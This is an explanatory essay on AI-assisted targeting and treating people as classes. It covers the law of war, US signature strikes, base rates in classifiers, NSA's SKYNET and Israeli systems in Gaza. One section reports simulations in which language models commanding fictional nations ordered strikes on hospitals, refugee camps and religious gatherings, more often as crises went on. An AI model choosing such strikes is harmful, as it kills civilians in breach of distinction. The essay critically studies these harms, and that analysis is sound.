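# AI-Assisted Targeting and Human Responsibility for Treating People as Classes

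## What does it mean to treat people as a class?

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to help armed forces and police decide whom to strike, arrest or search. The software analyzes phone records, location data, camera images and other material to score people, rank them or match one face against many others. A human then accepts or rejects the result. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) traces much of the recent interest to reports that Israel used such systems in Gaza and that they were also used in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

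Critics fear that AI-assisted targeting systems, or the people who use them, treat people as classes rather than as individuals. Here, treating people as a class means acting against a person because of features they share with a group, without judging that person's own conduct or situation. Defenders reply that a human still decides each case. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "treating people as a class" can describe several different practices.

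### Three practices under one name

People can choose targets by shared features. Suppose an army is looking for an armed group's couriers, and its analysts know that the couriers change SIM cards often and drive at night between two towns. The analysts list everyone who does both. The list includes a baker who often switches to a new cheap prepaid card and delivers bread between the towns before dawn, although nobody has any other reason to suspect him.

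People can also approve targets without looking at the individual, even when the evidence is about individuals. Suppose informants have supplied a separate file on each of forty men, with dates, places and witnesses. An officer with half an hour to spare reads three files, finds them sound and approves all forty men as targets. One of the unread files is about a man who only shares a name with the fighter the witness saw.

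A commander can also set the permitted harm by category. Suppose an order allows two civilian deaths in a strike on an ordinary fighter and twenty in a strike on a battalion commander. An officer studies one battalion commander for a week, has no doubt who he is, and finds that eighteen other people live in his building. That is below the limit, so the strike goes ahead. The officer has carefully examined the target as an individual, but the decision takes account of his neighbours only as a number to compare with the limit.

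These practices can occur separately. If somebody checks the baker's story and removes him from the list, the list was only a starting point for investigation, and nobody has yet acted against him as a member of a class. The accusations about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, involve all three practices, so an answer to one accusation can easily be mistaken for an answer to the others. It is a further moral question whether acting on class membership is wrong in itself, even when the sorting is accurate.

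### From data to a strike or an arrest

Most of the systems at issue are decision-support systems, software that collects and analyses data and recommends a decision, which a human then accepts or rejects. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three things such software can do. It can describe by filtering and flagging information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions, for example by nominating targets. A nomination is a person or place that a system or an analyst puts forward as a possible target.

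Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that armies have used tools of this kind for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same answer. For example, an officer enters an aircraft's fuel level and speed, and the program returns its range. The newer ones extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and users often find it hard to follow how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps the human decide well, when in many cases its use appears to shrink the human's role.

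Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes no harm until a human believes the output and acts on it. With a decision-support system, protection against error therefore depends on whether the reviewer, the human who accepts or rejects a nomination or a match, can challenge the output and does so.

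The line between the two kinds of system is not always sharp, because the same equipment can be either kind depending on its setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target itself.

Military doctrines divide targeting in various ways, which Blanchard and Bruun condense into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. Police work has no single equivalent, but its steps are roughly parallel. The table divides the phases further and marks the human decision at each step.

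| Step | Towards a strike | Towards an arrest | What a human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Commanders set the goals of a campaign | Police pick an offence or a suspect to pursue | Whom to look for, and why |
| Collection | Drones, satellites, phone intercepts and informants supply data | Cameras, databases, witnesses and informants supply data | What to collect, and about whom |
| Nomination | Software or an analyst puts forward a person or place | Software or an analyst puts forward a match or a name | How high a score must be to count, usually long beforehand |
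| Review | A reviewer accepts or rejects the nomination | An investigator accepts or rejects the match | Whether the nomination fits this person |
| Authorisation | A commander approves the attack and weighs the expected civilian harm | A judge issues a warrant, or an officer finds the grounds sufficient | Whether the law permits force against this person |
| Action | A crew locates the target and fires | Officers stop, search or arrest | Whether to go ahead, given what they now see |
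| Assessment | Analysts judge whom the strike hit | Prosecutors and courts test the evidence | Whether the earlier decisions were right |

Humans decide in every row, but whoever sets the cutoff score decides about everyone the software will ever score, while the reviewer decides about one person. Blanchard and Bruun note that AI moves some choices, such as general types of target, back to the design stage, and that ranking software influences which targets the user sees. In one of their examples of nomination, which is close to the baker's case, software marks a person as a potential target because data on his daily movements and habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

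The kind of output matters too. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports on a panel of lawyers and engineers at an international summit on military AI in The Hague. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said that when software only detects objects in satellite images, its findings pass through people who can catch errors, but when it selects actions, much less of that human buffer remains. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the law of war, warned against reducing the human to a spectator or a "rubber stamp". A signature at the review step is enough to meet the definition of a decision-support system, but it does not show that anyone has made a judgment about the person named.

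### The legal baseline in war

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule, called distinction, is that attackers may direct their operations only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol, but lawyers widely regard distinction and the duty to take precautions as customary law that binds every state.

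Distinction depends on the definition of a civilian. The ICRC's online casebook entry *Civilian person* defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a mass uprising against an invader. In other armed conflicts, a civilian is anyone who belongs to neither the state's forces nor an organised armed group. Article 50(1) of the protocol requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. A population keeps its civilian character even if some fighters are among it.

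These rules allow a person to be targeted by status or by conduct. Under targeting by status, an enemy soldier may be attacked because he is a soldier, whether or not he is fighting at that moment, unless he has surrendered, been captured or been too badly wounded to defend himself. Targeting by conduct applies to civilians, who lose protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities, and only while they do so. In its guidance on direct participation, the ICRC addressed the old problem of the man who farms by day and fights at night.

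The law of war permits one kind of class treatment. Nobody has to show that a particular conscript has done anything, only that he belongs to the enemy's army. Choosing people by a shared feature therefore cannot be unlawful in itself, which is awkward for critics of AI targeting. Legality depends on whether the feature is membership of a fighting force or only something that tends to go with membership.

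A uniform shows that someone belongs to an armed force, but when members of an armed group dress like everyone else, attackers have to infer their status from conduct. The *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2016) lists what American officials may consider, including how far a person performs functions for the group like those of a soldier in a national army, whether he gives or carries out orders within it, and whether he has done things that reliably show he is integrated into it. These questions are about the individual, and evidence such as SIM cards or night driving may help answer them but is not enough by itself. Davison made the same point in the discussion that Woodcock reports, saying that a system that detects a weapon in someone's hands supplies a technical proxy,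 while the lawfulness of attacking that person at that moment depends on behaviour and context that the proxy leaves out.

Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate, and they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Queguiner stresses in an article on the subject for the ICRC's journal that the word "feasible" limits these duties. An army under fire cannot investigate each person as a court would. But the duties fall on human planners, and a bulk signature on forty files is hard to reconcile with doing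 everything feasible unless nobody had the time to do more.

The excessiveness test is also relevant to ceilings on civilian deaths, because it compares the harm and the advantage that planners expect from each attack. A fixed allowance for each rank of target can serve as an upper limit beyond which officers must ask permission. But officers who rely on the allowance alone skip this comparison, even though killing one battalion commander may bring a large advantage in a given week and killing another almost none. The protocol contains a related rule about places, under which a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target.

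### The legal baseline in policing

Peacetime policing has no counterpart to targeting by status. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and the courts have read it to require suspicion of the individual. The standard example is the Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979).

In March 1976 an informant told an Illinois agent that a bartender named Greg kept tinfoil packets on his person and behind the bar of the Aurora Tap Tavern, and would have heroin for sale that Monday. A judge issued a warrant to search the tavern and Greg. Seven or eight officers arrived and announced a search for weapons, and one of them patted down every customer, between nine and thirteen people. When he patted down Ventura Ybarra, who was standing by a pinball machine, he felt a cigarette pack with objects in it. He moved on to the other customers, then came back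 some minutes later and pulled out the pack, which held six tinfoil packets of heroin.

The Court ruled for Ybarra by six votes to three. The police had good grounds to search the tavern and the bartender, but all they knew about Ybarra was that he was in a public bar at a time when someone else probably had heroin to sell. Being near a suspect does not by itself justify a search; the grounds for searching a person must be "particularized with respect to that person". The majority also found the first pat-down unjustified. Officers may frisk someone for weapons on less evidence than a full search requires, but they need a reasonable belief that this person is armed and dangerous. The most the officer could point to was Ybarra's three-quarter-length lumber jacket, which was ordinary clothing for Illinois in early March.

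Illinois's fallback argument resembles the argument for scoring people by association. The state proposed that, in a small place where police expect to find drugs, officers should be able to search anyone they reasonably believe to be connected with the drug trade. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, relying on an earlier case in which it had held that a man does not lose his immunity from search by sitting in a suspect's car.

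Ybarra did have heroin on him, so the inference from the company he kept was correct, but the search was still unlawful. Even a system that flagged the right people often enough would not meet the Court's requirement unless its output included information about the person beyond their group membership. Probable cause is itself a judgment of likelihood, though, so the decision does not settle how much a statistical score could contribute alongside other evidence.

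### Classes before AI

Treating people as a class predates machine learning. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes Colin Powell, later the American secretary of state, who remembered the abbreviation MAM, for military-age male, from his tours in Vietnam. Powell recalled that if a helicopter crew spotted a peasant who looked remotely suspicious, the pilot fired in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took the movement as proof of hostile intent and aimed the next burst at him.

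The best-documented recent case is the American drone campaign in Pakistan and Yemen. MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012) distinguishes "personality strikes", aimed at known individuals, from "signature strikes", aimed at groups of unidentified men who show characteristics that analysts associate with terrorism. According to Zenko, signature strikes began in early 2008 under President George W. Bush, when operators in Pakistan were allowed to hit convoys that looked like those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders if they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer Bush loosened the standard again, to what one of his officials described as roughly what would seem reasonable to a reasonable man.

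Zenko also argues that the first American targeted killing, in Yemen in November 2002, was a signature strike. That stretches the term, because the strike had a named target. An analyst who had listened to recordings of Abu Ali al-Harithi for years recognised his voice on an intercepted call before the strike. The term better describes how the other five men in the vehicle were treated. The CIA was not sure who they were, and did not know that one of them was an American citizen. The women of the party were travelling in a second car, and an unnamed official said that otherwise "we wouldn't have fired". In effect, whether a passenger's presence could stop the strike depended on their sex.

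Barack Obama inherited the practice. In the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account, which Zenko relays, the CIA's deputy director told the new president that his officers could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama answered that this was not good enough for him. But he let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen. Some of his officials disliked the signatures. The American Civil Liberties Union cites a State Department complaint that any group of "three guys doing jumping jacks" looked to the CIA like a terrorist training camp.

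During the same years, the same government ran a process that looks like the opposite of class treatment. *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) describes how more than a hundred security officials met by video link every week or so to review the biographies of suspects in Yemen and Somalia, a process they called "nominations". Participants pressed one another for evidence. One asked whether a man who opened a gate for someone would count as an al-Qaeda "facilitator". A name could take five or six sessions to pass, and the president had to approve it. The government scrutinised these named men while also striking unnamed ones, so evidence of care in one part of a targeting programme is poor evidence about the rest of it.

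The most disputed claim is about how civilian casualties were counted. Becker and Shane, citing several administration officials, reported that the official method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence clears them after their deaths. Officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that al-Qaeda is secretive and paranoid, so people found with its leaders or in places where it is active are probably up to no good. Others in the government objected. One called the method "guilt by association" and complained that the agency counted corpses without being sure whose they were. Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe the administration's very low civilian death tolls.

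The report described how deaths were counted after a strike, not how targets were chosen, though commentators quickly conflated the two. Gabor Rona of Human Rights First, for instance, told ProPublica for its *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* that he had never heard of age and location alone making someone targetable. Still, the two are connected. If planners assume that every man near a target is a combatant, they will expect few civilian deaths from a strike, and few will appear in the records afterwards. This reverses the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, because a dead man counts as a combatant until someone proves otherwise.

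It is uncertain how far officials went. The White House declined to comment on the record to ProPublica, but an anonymous official confirmed a narrower version. He said that when the government knows people in a house are building bombs or plotting an attack, it assumes that all the fighting-age men there are involved. That inference is much more defensible than one based on age, sex and presence in a strike zone, because it relies on a specific place and activity. ProPublica could not establish whether the method was new, or whether it covered all covert strikes or only the CIA's.

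Four years later, the ODNI officially denied this. Its 2016 summary stated that males of military age may be non-combatants and that the government does not deem all such males near a target to be combatants. The *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) repeated the wording that January. The earlier summary also reported that 473 strikes outside the main war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By that count, non-combatants were between 2 and 5 per cent of the dead. Estimates by non-governmental organisations for the same period ranged from over 200 non-combatant deaths to slightly more than 900. The ODNI attributed the gap to intelligence that outsiders lack and to misinformation spread by armed groups.

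The denial is somewhat credible because the ODNI also stated that its upper figures include deaths for which it had too little evidence to call the person a combatant. This is the reverse of the rule Becker and Shane described. But the denial is in the present tense and does not address what analysts did in 2012, and a government that presumed guilt only for men in certain houses could truthfully deny presuming it for all men. Outsiders also cannot check the classified assessments behind the totals. News outlets repeated the official labels, and The Intercept (2014) complained that they were still describing unidentified victims of drone strikes as militants.

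People did the classifying in all these cases. Analysts chose the signatures, and colleagues could object to any they thought absurd, as the State Department officials did. On the panel that Woodcock reports, Davison described targeting armed men of a certain age in a certain area as an existing practice with no lawful basis, and warned that an algorithm that learned to do the same would encode that unlawful practice. What AI adds to such practices depends on whether it only applies old signatures to many more people or also uses signatures that nobody can state clearly enough to dispute.

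## How do AI systems sort people into target classes?

For the older drone signatures, analysts began with a description of suspicious behaviour and looked for people who fitted it. With machine learning, analysts instead begin with a set of people who they believe belong to the class, and the software finds statistical patterns that separate those people from everyone else. It then searches the rest of the population for people who fit the patterns.

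Human Rights Watch (2024) found a public talk from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military first used in Gaza in 2021. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said that the system starts from a list of previously incriminated people and completes in seconds a search that once took hundreds of investigators weeks. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or a closely related system, but this is an inference.

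### From known examples to a list

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to find the members of an armed group in a territory of one million people. The group has 30,000 members there, but the army can only guess at the number.

Suppose an army has the names of 500 people whom it considers members of an armed group. It captured some of them with weapons and took the other names from a seized payroll, which also covers the group's drivers, its cooks and the nurses at a clinic it runs. Someone chose to count the nurses as members, so all 500 people have the same label in the training data, and nothing in that label distinguishes a nurse from a gunner. The software will then flag people who live like nurses as well as people who live like gunners, and both will count as correct matches by the army's own standard. Such mistakes in the training data are called label errors, and they are hard to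 notice later because the army will probably test the system against the same labels.

Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to banned organisations. Human Rights Watch worries that if the training data for a targeting tool used similarly broad definitions, the tool would flag civilians even when it worked as designed. Human Rights Watch has no evidence of which definitions the developers used.

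The army also lacks a list of confirmed civilians. Developers can work without one by using positive-unlabelled learning, the technique in the Unit 8200 talk, which trains a system on known members and on many people whose status nobody has determined. But a random sample of 100,000 people from the invented territory would include about 3,000 members of the group. If the system treated the whole sample as outsiders, it would learn to count the habits of those 3,000 as evidence that someone is not a member. Statisticians can correct for this if they know what share of the population belongs to the group, but that is one of the things the army is trying to find out. Without confirmed civilians, nobody can directly count how many civilians the system flags either.

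Classifying people from known examples can work well when those examples are typical of the class, so Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the process rests largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too harsh as a verdict on the method in general. But known members of an armed group are often not typical. They are the ones who got caught, and more careful members may behave quite differently.

The software cannot directly observe whether someone belongs to a target class, so it needs proxies, measurable traits that tend to go with membership. Human Rights Watch takes several examples from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, including being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. War makes these proxies less reliable. A family that flees a bombed house changes its address, and people replace phones when a device breaks or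 a network fails. A system trained in a quieter year might therefore give displaced civilians higher scores.

At this step, the data leave out the individual's reasons for acting. The baker in the earlier example would appear as a man with new SIM cards and regular night journeys, with no indication that he bakes bread. People choose what data to collect and which traits to feed into the model. Most of these traits are also recorded from a device and then attributed to a person, so if a man lends his phone to his brother, the system may score one of them on the other's behaviour.

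Next, the software combines the traits into a model. A very simple model would add a few points for each trait. More complex models also score combinations, so frequent SIM changes might count for little alone but for a lot in someone who also travels at night. Developers choose the type of model and decide which mistakes are most important to avoid, but nobody writes the combinations down in advance, which makes them harder to dispute. American officials could mock the "jumping jacks" signature because somebody had put it into words. Critics of a model with dozens of interacting traits have no such description to attack, although an analyst can still change one trait at a time and see how the score changes.

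The model then produces a score for every person in the data. Lavender reportedly used a scale from 1 to 100 (Nadibaidze and colleagues), and its reported training material included photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections (Fortune, 2024). The score doesn't show which data produced it. One man may score 83 because of whom he calls and another because of where he sleeps, and an investigator would need to ask them different questions. A score of 83 can be read as an 83 per cent chance of membership only if someone has checked that about 83 in every 100 people with that score are members.

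Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates presumptions about who may be attacked, whereas the law presumes that people are civilians. A score does not create a legal presumption by itself, but the objection has force when an officer treats a high score as enough to decide that someone may be attacked, or when a man with a high score is treated as a target until he is shown to be a civilian.

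Finally, someone sets the threshold, the score above which a person counts as a member of the target class, and everyone above it goes on a list. If the list shows only names, a man who barely passed the threshold looks the same as one who scored far above it. Human Rights Watch cites reports that Israeli officers set this threshold for Lavender. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account and says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives the military may attack.

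### What the threshold decides

Suppose the army in the invented case considers two thresholds. The strict one flags 80 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of everyone else, while the looser one flags 95 per cent of the members and 4 per cent of everyone else. The percentage of non-members whom a system flags is its false-positive rate, and the share of flagged people who belong to the class is its precision.

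| Invented example | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, out of 30,000 | 24,000 | 28,500 |
| Outsiders flagged, out of 970,000 | 9,700 | 38,800 |
| Names on the list | 33,700 | 67,300 |
| Precision | 71% | 42% |

Most of the people on the looser list are outsiders, even though its false-positive rate is only 4 per cent. There are about 32 outsiders for every member, so the 4 per cent of outsiders who are wrongly flagged outnumber the members on the list, which includes nearly all members. Statisticians call the share of members in the whole population the base rate, and people who overlook it tend to trust a flag far too much.

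The averages also obscure how inaccurate the extra names are. Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one adds 33,600 people to the list, of whom only 4,500, or about 13 per cent, are members. The army therefore adds more than six outsiders for each further member it finds. An officer who knows that 42 per cent of the people on the looser list are members will still greatly overestimate how likely the newly added people are to be members.

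No calculation can determine the correct threshold, because it depends on what happens to the people on the list. If an analyst only takes a closer look at each of them, the looser threshold intrudes on more people's privacy and takes more of the analysts' time. At ten minutes a name, the analysts would need about 11,200 hours to get through the looser list and about half that for the strict one. If the army attacks people on the strength of the list, then in setting the threshold it decides how many outsiders it is willing to kill for each further member. An army that lowers its threshold because it is running out of targets is making that decision, even if no one describes it that way.

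Precision also falls when members make up a smaller share of the population. Suppose the army takes the same system to another territory of a million people, where the group has only 3,000 members, and keeps the strict threshold. If the error rates stay the same, the system flags 2,400 members and 9,970 outsiders, and its precision falls from 71 to 19 per cent. Precision can also fall within one territory as members flee, die or go to prison while the army continues to search the people who remain.

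### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

The word "accurate" can refer to several different quantities, and in the invented case they come out very far apart.

Accuracy may mean the share of all the system's judgments that are correct, including those about people it does not flag. By this measure the strict threshold is 98.4 per cent accurate and the looser one 96 per cent, although more than half of the people on the looser list are outsiders. Because 97 per cent of the population are outsiders, a system that flagged nobody would be 97 per cent accurate, which is higher than the looser threshold, even though it would find no members.

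"90 per cent accurate" may also mean that the system flags 90 per cent of the members, which does not specify how many outsiders it also flags. Or it may mean that the system correctly classifies 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of outsiders. The army's list would then contain 27,000 members and 97,000 outsiders, a precision of 22 per cent.

Precision matters most to someone on the list. At 90 per cent precision, one person in ten on the list is an outsider. A system that finds 24,000 members at that precision also flags about 2,700 outsiders, which requires a false-positive rate below 0.3 per cent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, relays a +972 Magazine report that the Israeli military considered a misidentification rate of about 10 per cent tolerable for Lavender. If that was the share of flagged people who were outsiders, it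 was a much better result than a 10 per cent false-positive rate across Gaza would have been.

Even precision depends on what the checkers count as correct. If the army in the invented case checks a sample of its list against the payroll, every nurse on the list counts as a correct identification.

### SKYNET

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, built a system of this kind called SKYNET. Some of its test results became public in May 2015 through leaked 2012 slides from an internal presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015).

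The NSA was looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Intelligence agencies usually trace such people by following calls outward from a known phone. The NSA analysts instead searched for different people who used their phones in similar ways. Their pool was every phone identity seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan, about 55 million. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports 80 variables per user. One useful sign was the number of different cell towers a phone connected to, because the known couriers travelled more than typical phone users.

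The analysts had only seven known couriers' phones. To test the system, they hid one of the seven, trained the software on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden one. They repeated this for each courier, assuming that the random phones belonged to people of no interest. This assumption was safer than it would be for the armed group in the invented case, because couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders were presumably far rarer than one person in thirty.

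Their early attempt measured how close each phone's behaviour was to the couriers' average. At a threshold that caught half of the couriers, it also flagged 20 per cent of everyone else. They then tried a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their results. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone's behaviour. At a threshold that again caught half of the couriers, the random forest flagged 0.18 per cent of everyone else.

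The analysts looked for more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data brought the false-positive rate down to 0.008 per cent. The new examples were doubtful, since a number may appear in a report about couriers for many reasons. The analysts had also selected them partly for their travel, which was one of the things the system was supposed to learn about. The system got slightly worse on another measure, which averages how near the top of the ranking the hidden couriers came.

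Both error rates are small, but applied to the whole pool they would wrongly flag thousands of people. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that 0.18 per cent of 55 million is about 99,000 people. The lower rate gives 4,400. If, for illustration, 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the system would find 500 of them, and its precision would be about 0.5 per cent at the higher error rate and 10 per cent at the lower one.

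Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, considered the random forest a good method but thought the NSA had too little training data, that the data was unrepresentative, and that the validation was inadequate. SC Magazine reported his criticism and quoted Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise, who warned that such a small training set could make the results look better than they were.

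The criticism applies most strongly to the share of couriers that the system missed. With only seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes that share by 14 percentage points. If the seven worked for the same people or travelled the same roads, the test showed that the system could find a colleague of the other six, which is easier than finding a courier in an unconnected network. The false-positive rate is more reliable because the analysts could measure it on many thousands of phones, although a rate of 0.008 per cent means only eight false positives in 100,000 phones.

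The analysts also ran the system on all 55 million phones and looked at the 100 with the highest scores. Six were already under NSA surveillance, compared with an average of 0.13 for 100 phones picked at random. This was a 46-fold improvement on chance, as the NSA said, but the other 94 phones that most resembled a courier's belonged to people the agency had not been monitoring. Some of these people may have been the undiscovered couriers the system was meant to find, but the test could not distinguish couriers from, for example, bus drivers. It measured agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong.

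One of SKYNET's results shows how a proxy can fail. According to the archive record for the NSA slides, the slides label Ahmed Zaidan, a reporter for Al Jazeera, as a member of a terrorist group on the basis of his travel to Peshawar and Lahore. Journalists who cover armed groups have to go where those groups are and talk to their contacts. On the traits that SKYNET measured, Zaidan may well have resembled a courier more closely than almost anyone else in Pakistan, and an analyst who knew he was a journalist would have understood why.

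It is unclear what the NSA did with SKYNET. Its analysts called their findings preliminary and wrote that much work remained. Popular Science notes that the agency may since have refined or dropped the method. The slides concern phones to monitor, and nothing in them shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike.

Some commentators suspected that SKYNET contributed to deadly strikes. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* set the programme beside a 2014 remark by a former director of both the NSA and the CIA that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people said. The remark supports the view that phone records contributed to American strikes, but it was not about SKYNET. SC Magazine thought the claim of thousands of deaths was probably wrong, and the official strike figures also count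 against it. The American government reported fewer than 2,700 deaths, including combatants, from all its strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015. The 99,000 false matches are an estimate of how many innocent people the system would have brought under suspicion if the agency had used it at that threshold. They are not a death toll, even if the official count is too low.

### Do language models choose targets themselves?

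Scoring systems such as SKYNET do one narrow job, and somebody has to define the class before they can start. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can answer almost any question. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and it would be a mistake to assume that a language model fails in the same way as a random forest.

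One product can combine the two. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines data from satellites, radar, social media and other sources. Palantir advertises a feature that lets users ask the system questions and request recommendations in plain English. If an officer asked a language model which people in a district looked like couriers, nobody would first have to assemble a list of known couriers. The idea of a courier would come from the text the developers had trained the model on, and an outsider would find it even harder to tell who had counted as an example.

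There is little public evidence on how language models answer questions of that sort. Researchers have instead examined how the models behave when they command a country at war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations with three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries in a 14-day crisis that began when a fictional state, Oceana, launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. Every day each country could send messages and take up to three actions from a menu of 30, and the software then summarised the consequences for the next day.

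The options ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, and five were on dual-use targets that serve both civilians and armies, such as ports and power stations. The other five were on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. The descriptions were blunt, and the one for a strike on a residential city mentioned widespread civilian casualties. Drinkall's prompt also told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives.

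All three models chose civilian targets in some of the simulations, at very different rates.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

A simulation counted towards the middle column if any of the six countries ordered a civilian strike on any of the 14 days. Six countries with three actions a day could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes would be under 2 per cent of the maximum. But the law of war does not permit attacks on hospitals just because they are rare. The differences between models are also less certain than they appear in the table. Only Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 had a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. Simulations with Gemini-2.5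 and GPT-4o were both significantly less likely than those with LLaMA-3.1 to contain any such strike.

The models struck civilians more often as the simulated crisis went on. Over the first four days, an average of 2.5 per cent of the simulations included a civilian strike each day. Over the last five days, the daily average was 25.3 per cent, and 47.3 per cent for LLaMA-3.1. Testing the models with a single question about the opening attack would have missed most of this behaviour.

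Drinkall also told the models that the war was in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, keeping the rest of the scenario identical. The region had no detectable effect on the number of civilian strikes, but with only ten simulations for each model in each region, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The region did affect how many dual-use strikes some models ordered. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 ordered 1.82 times as many in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA-3.1 ordered 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe.

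Drinkall acknowledges the limits of the set-up. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which may have pushed the models towards violence. He had no human players for comparison, so the results do not show whether officers would have done better with the same menu. He also tested ordinary commercial versions of the models, and a military contractor might train its own version to behave differently. The companies have since replaced all three models, so the rates in the table should not be applied to current systems. The newer *WARBENCH* (2026) aims to test leading commercial models in extreme military scenarios and find their blind spots about international law.

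Drinkall's findings concern the choice of civilian objects, not whether a model treats a people as a target. A strike on a hospital violates the principle of distinction whoever the patients are. Treating a people as a target means regarding a person as more suspicious, or his death as less serious, because of his ethnicity, religion or nationality. The simulations could not reveal this because their countries were fictional and anonymous, which Drinkall intended so that the models would not rely on what they had learned about real states. The models also chose from a menu of places to bomb and never had to judge an individual.

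The name of a region is a weak stand-in for a people, so neither the lack of a regional effect on civilian strikes nor the extra dual-use strikes in some regions shows whether the models have such bias. Drinkall proposes follow-up studies that use real countries instead of anonymous ones to look for targeting biases related to race, culture and religion. The closest equivalent for scoring individuals would be to give a model the same file on a suspect many times, changing only his name, faith or nationality, and see whether its answer changes.

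## What is known about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza?

Information about the systems that Israel used in Gaza comes from the military's own publicity, talks by its officers and, above all, soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously because describing military technology without approval is a crime in Israel. Outsiders cannot run experiments like Drinkall's on these systems. The soldiers' accounts concern the war that followed the attack on southern Israel led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, on 7 October 2023. Militants killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 240 in that attack.

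### The three systems

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people for an investigation in December 2024, described it as software that combines the results of hundreds of prediction programs. These programs search intercepted calls, satellite images, drone footage and social media. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging over buried rockets. A former officer said that the tools did a week's work in half an hour. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's store of approved targets.

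Some of these structures are plainly military, such as tunnels, and others are the family homes of suspected militants. Citing media reports, Human Rights Watch also lists "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. If that is accurate, people had decided to attack that kind of structure, and the Gospel did not misclassify those structures as military objects.

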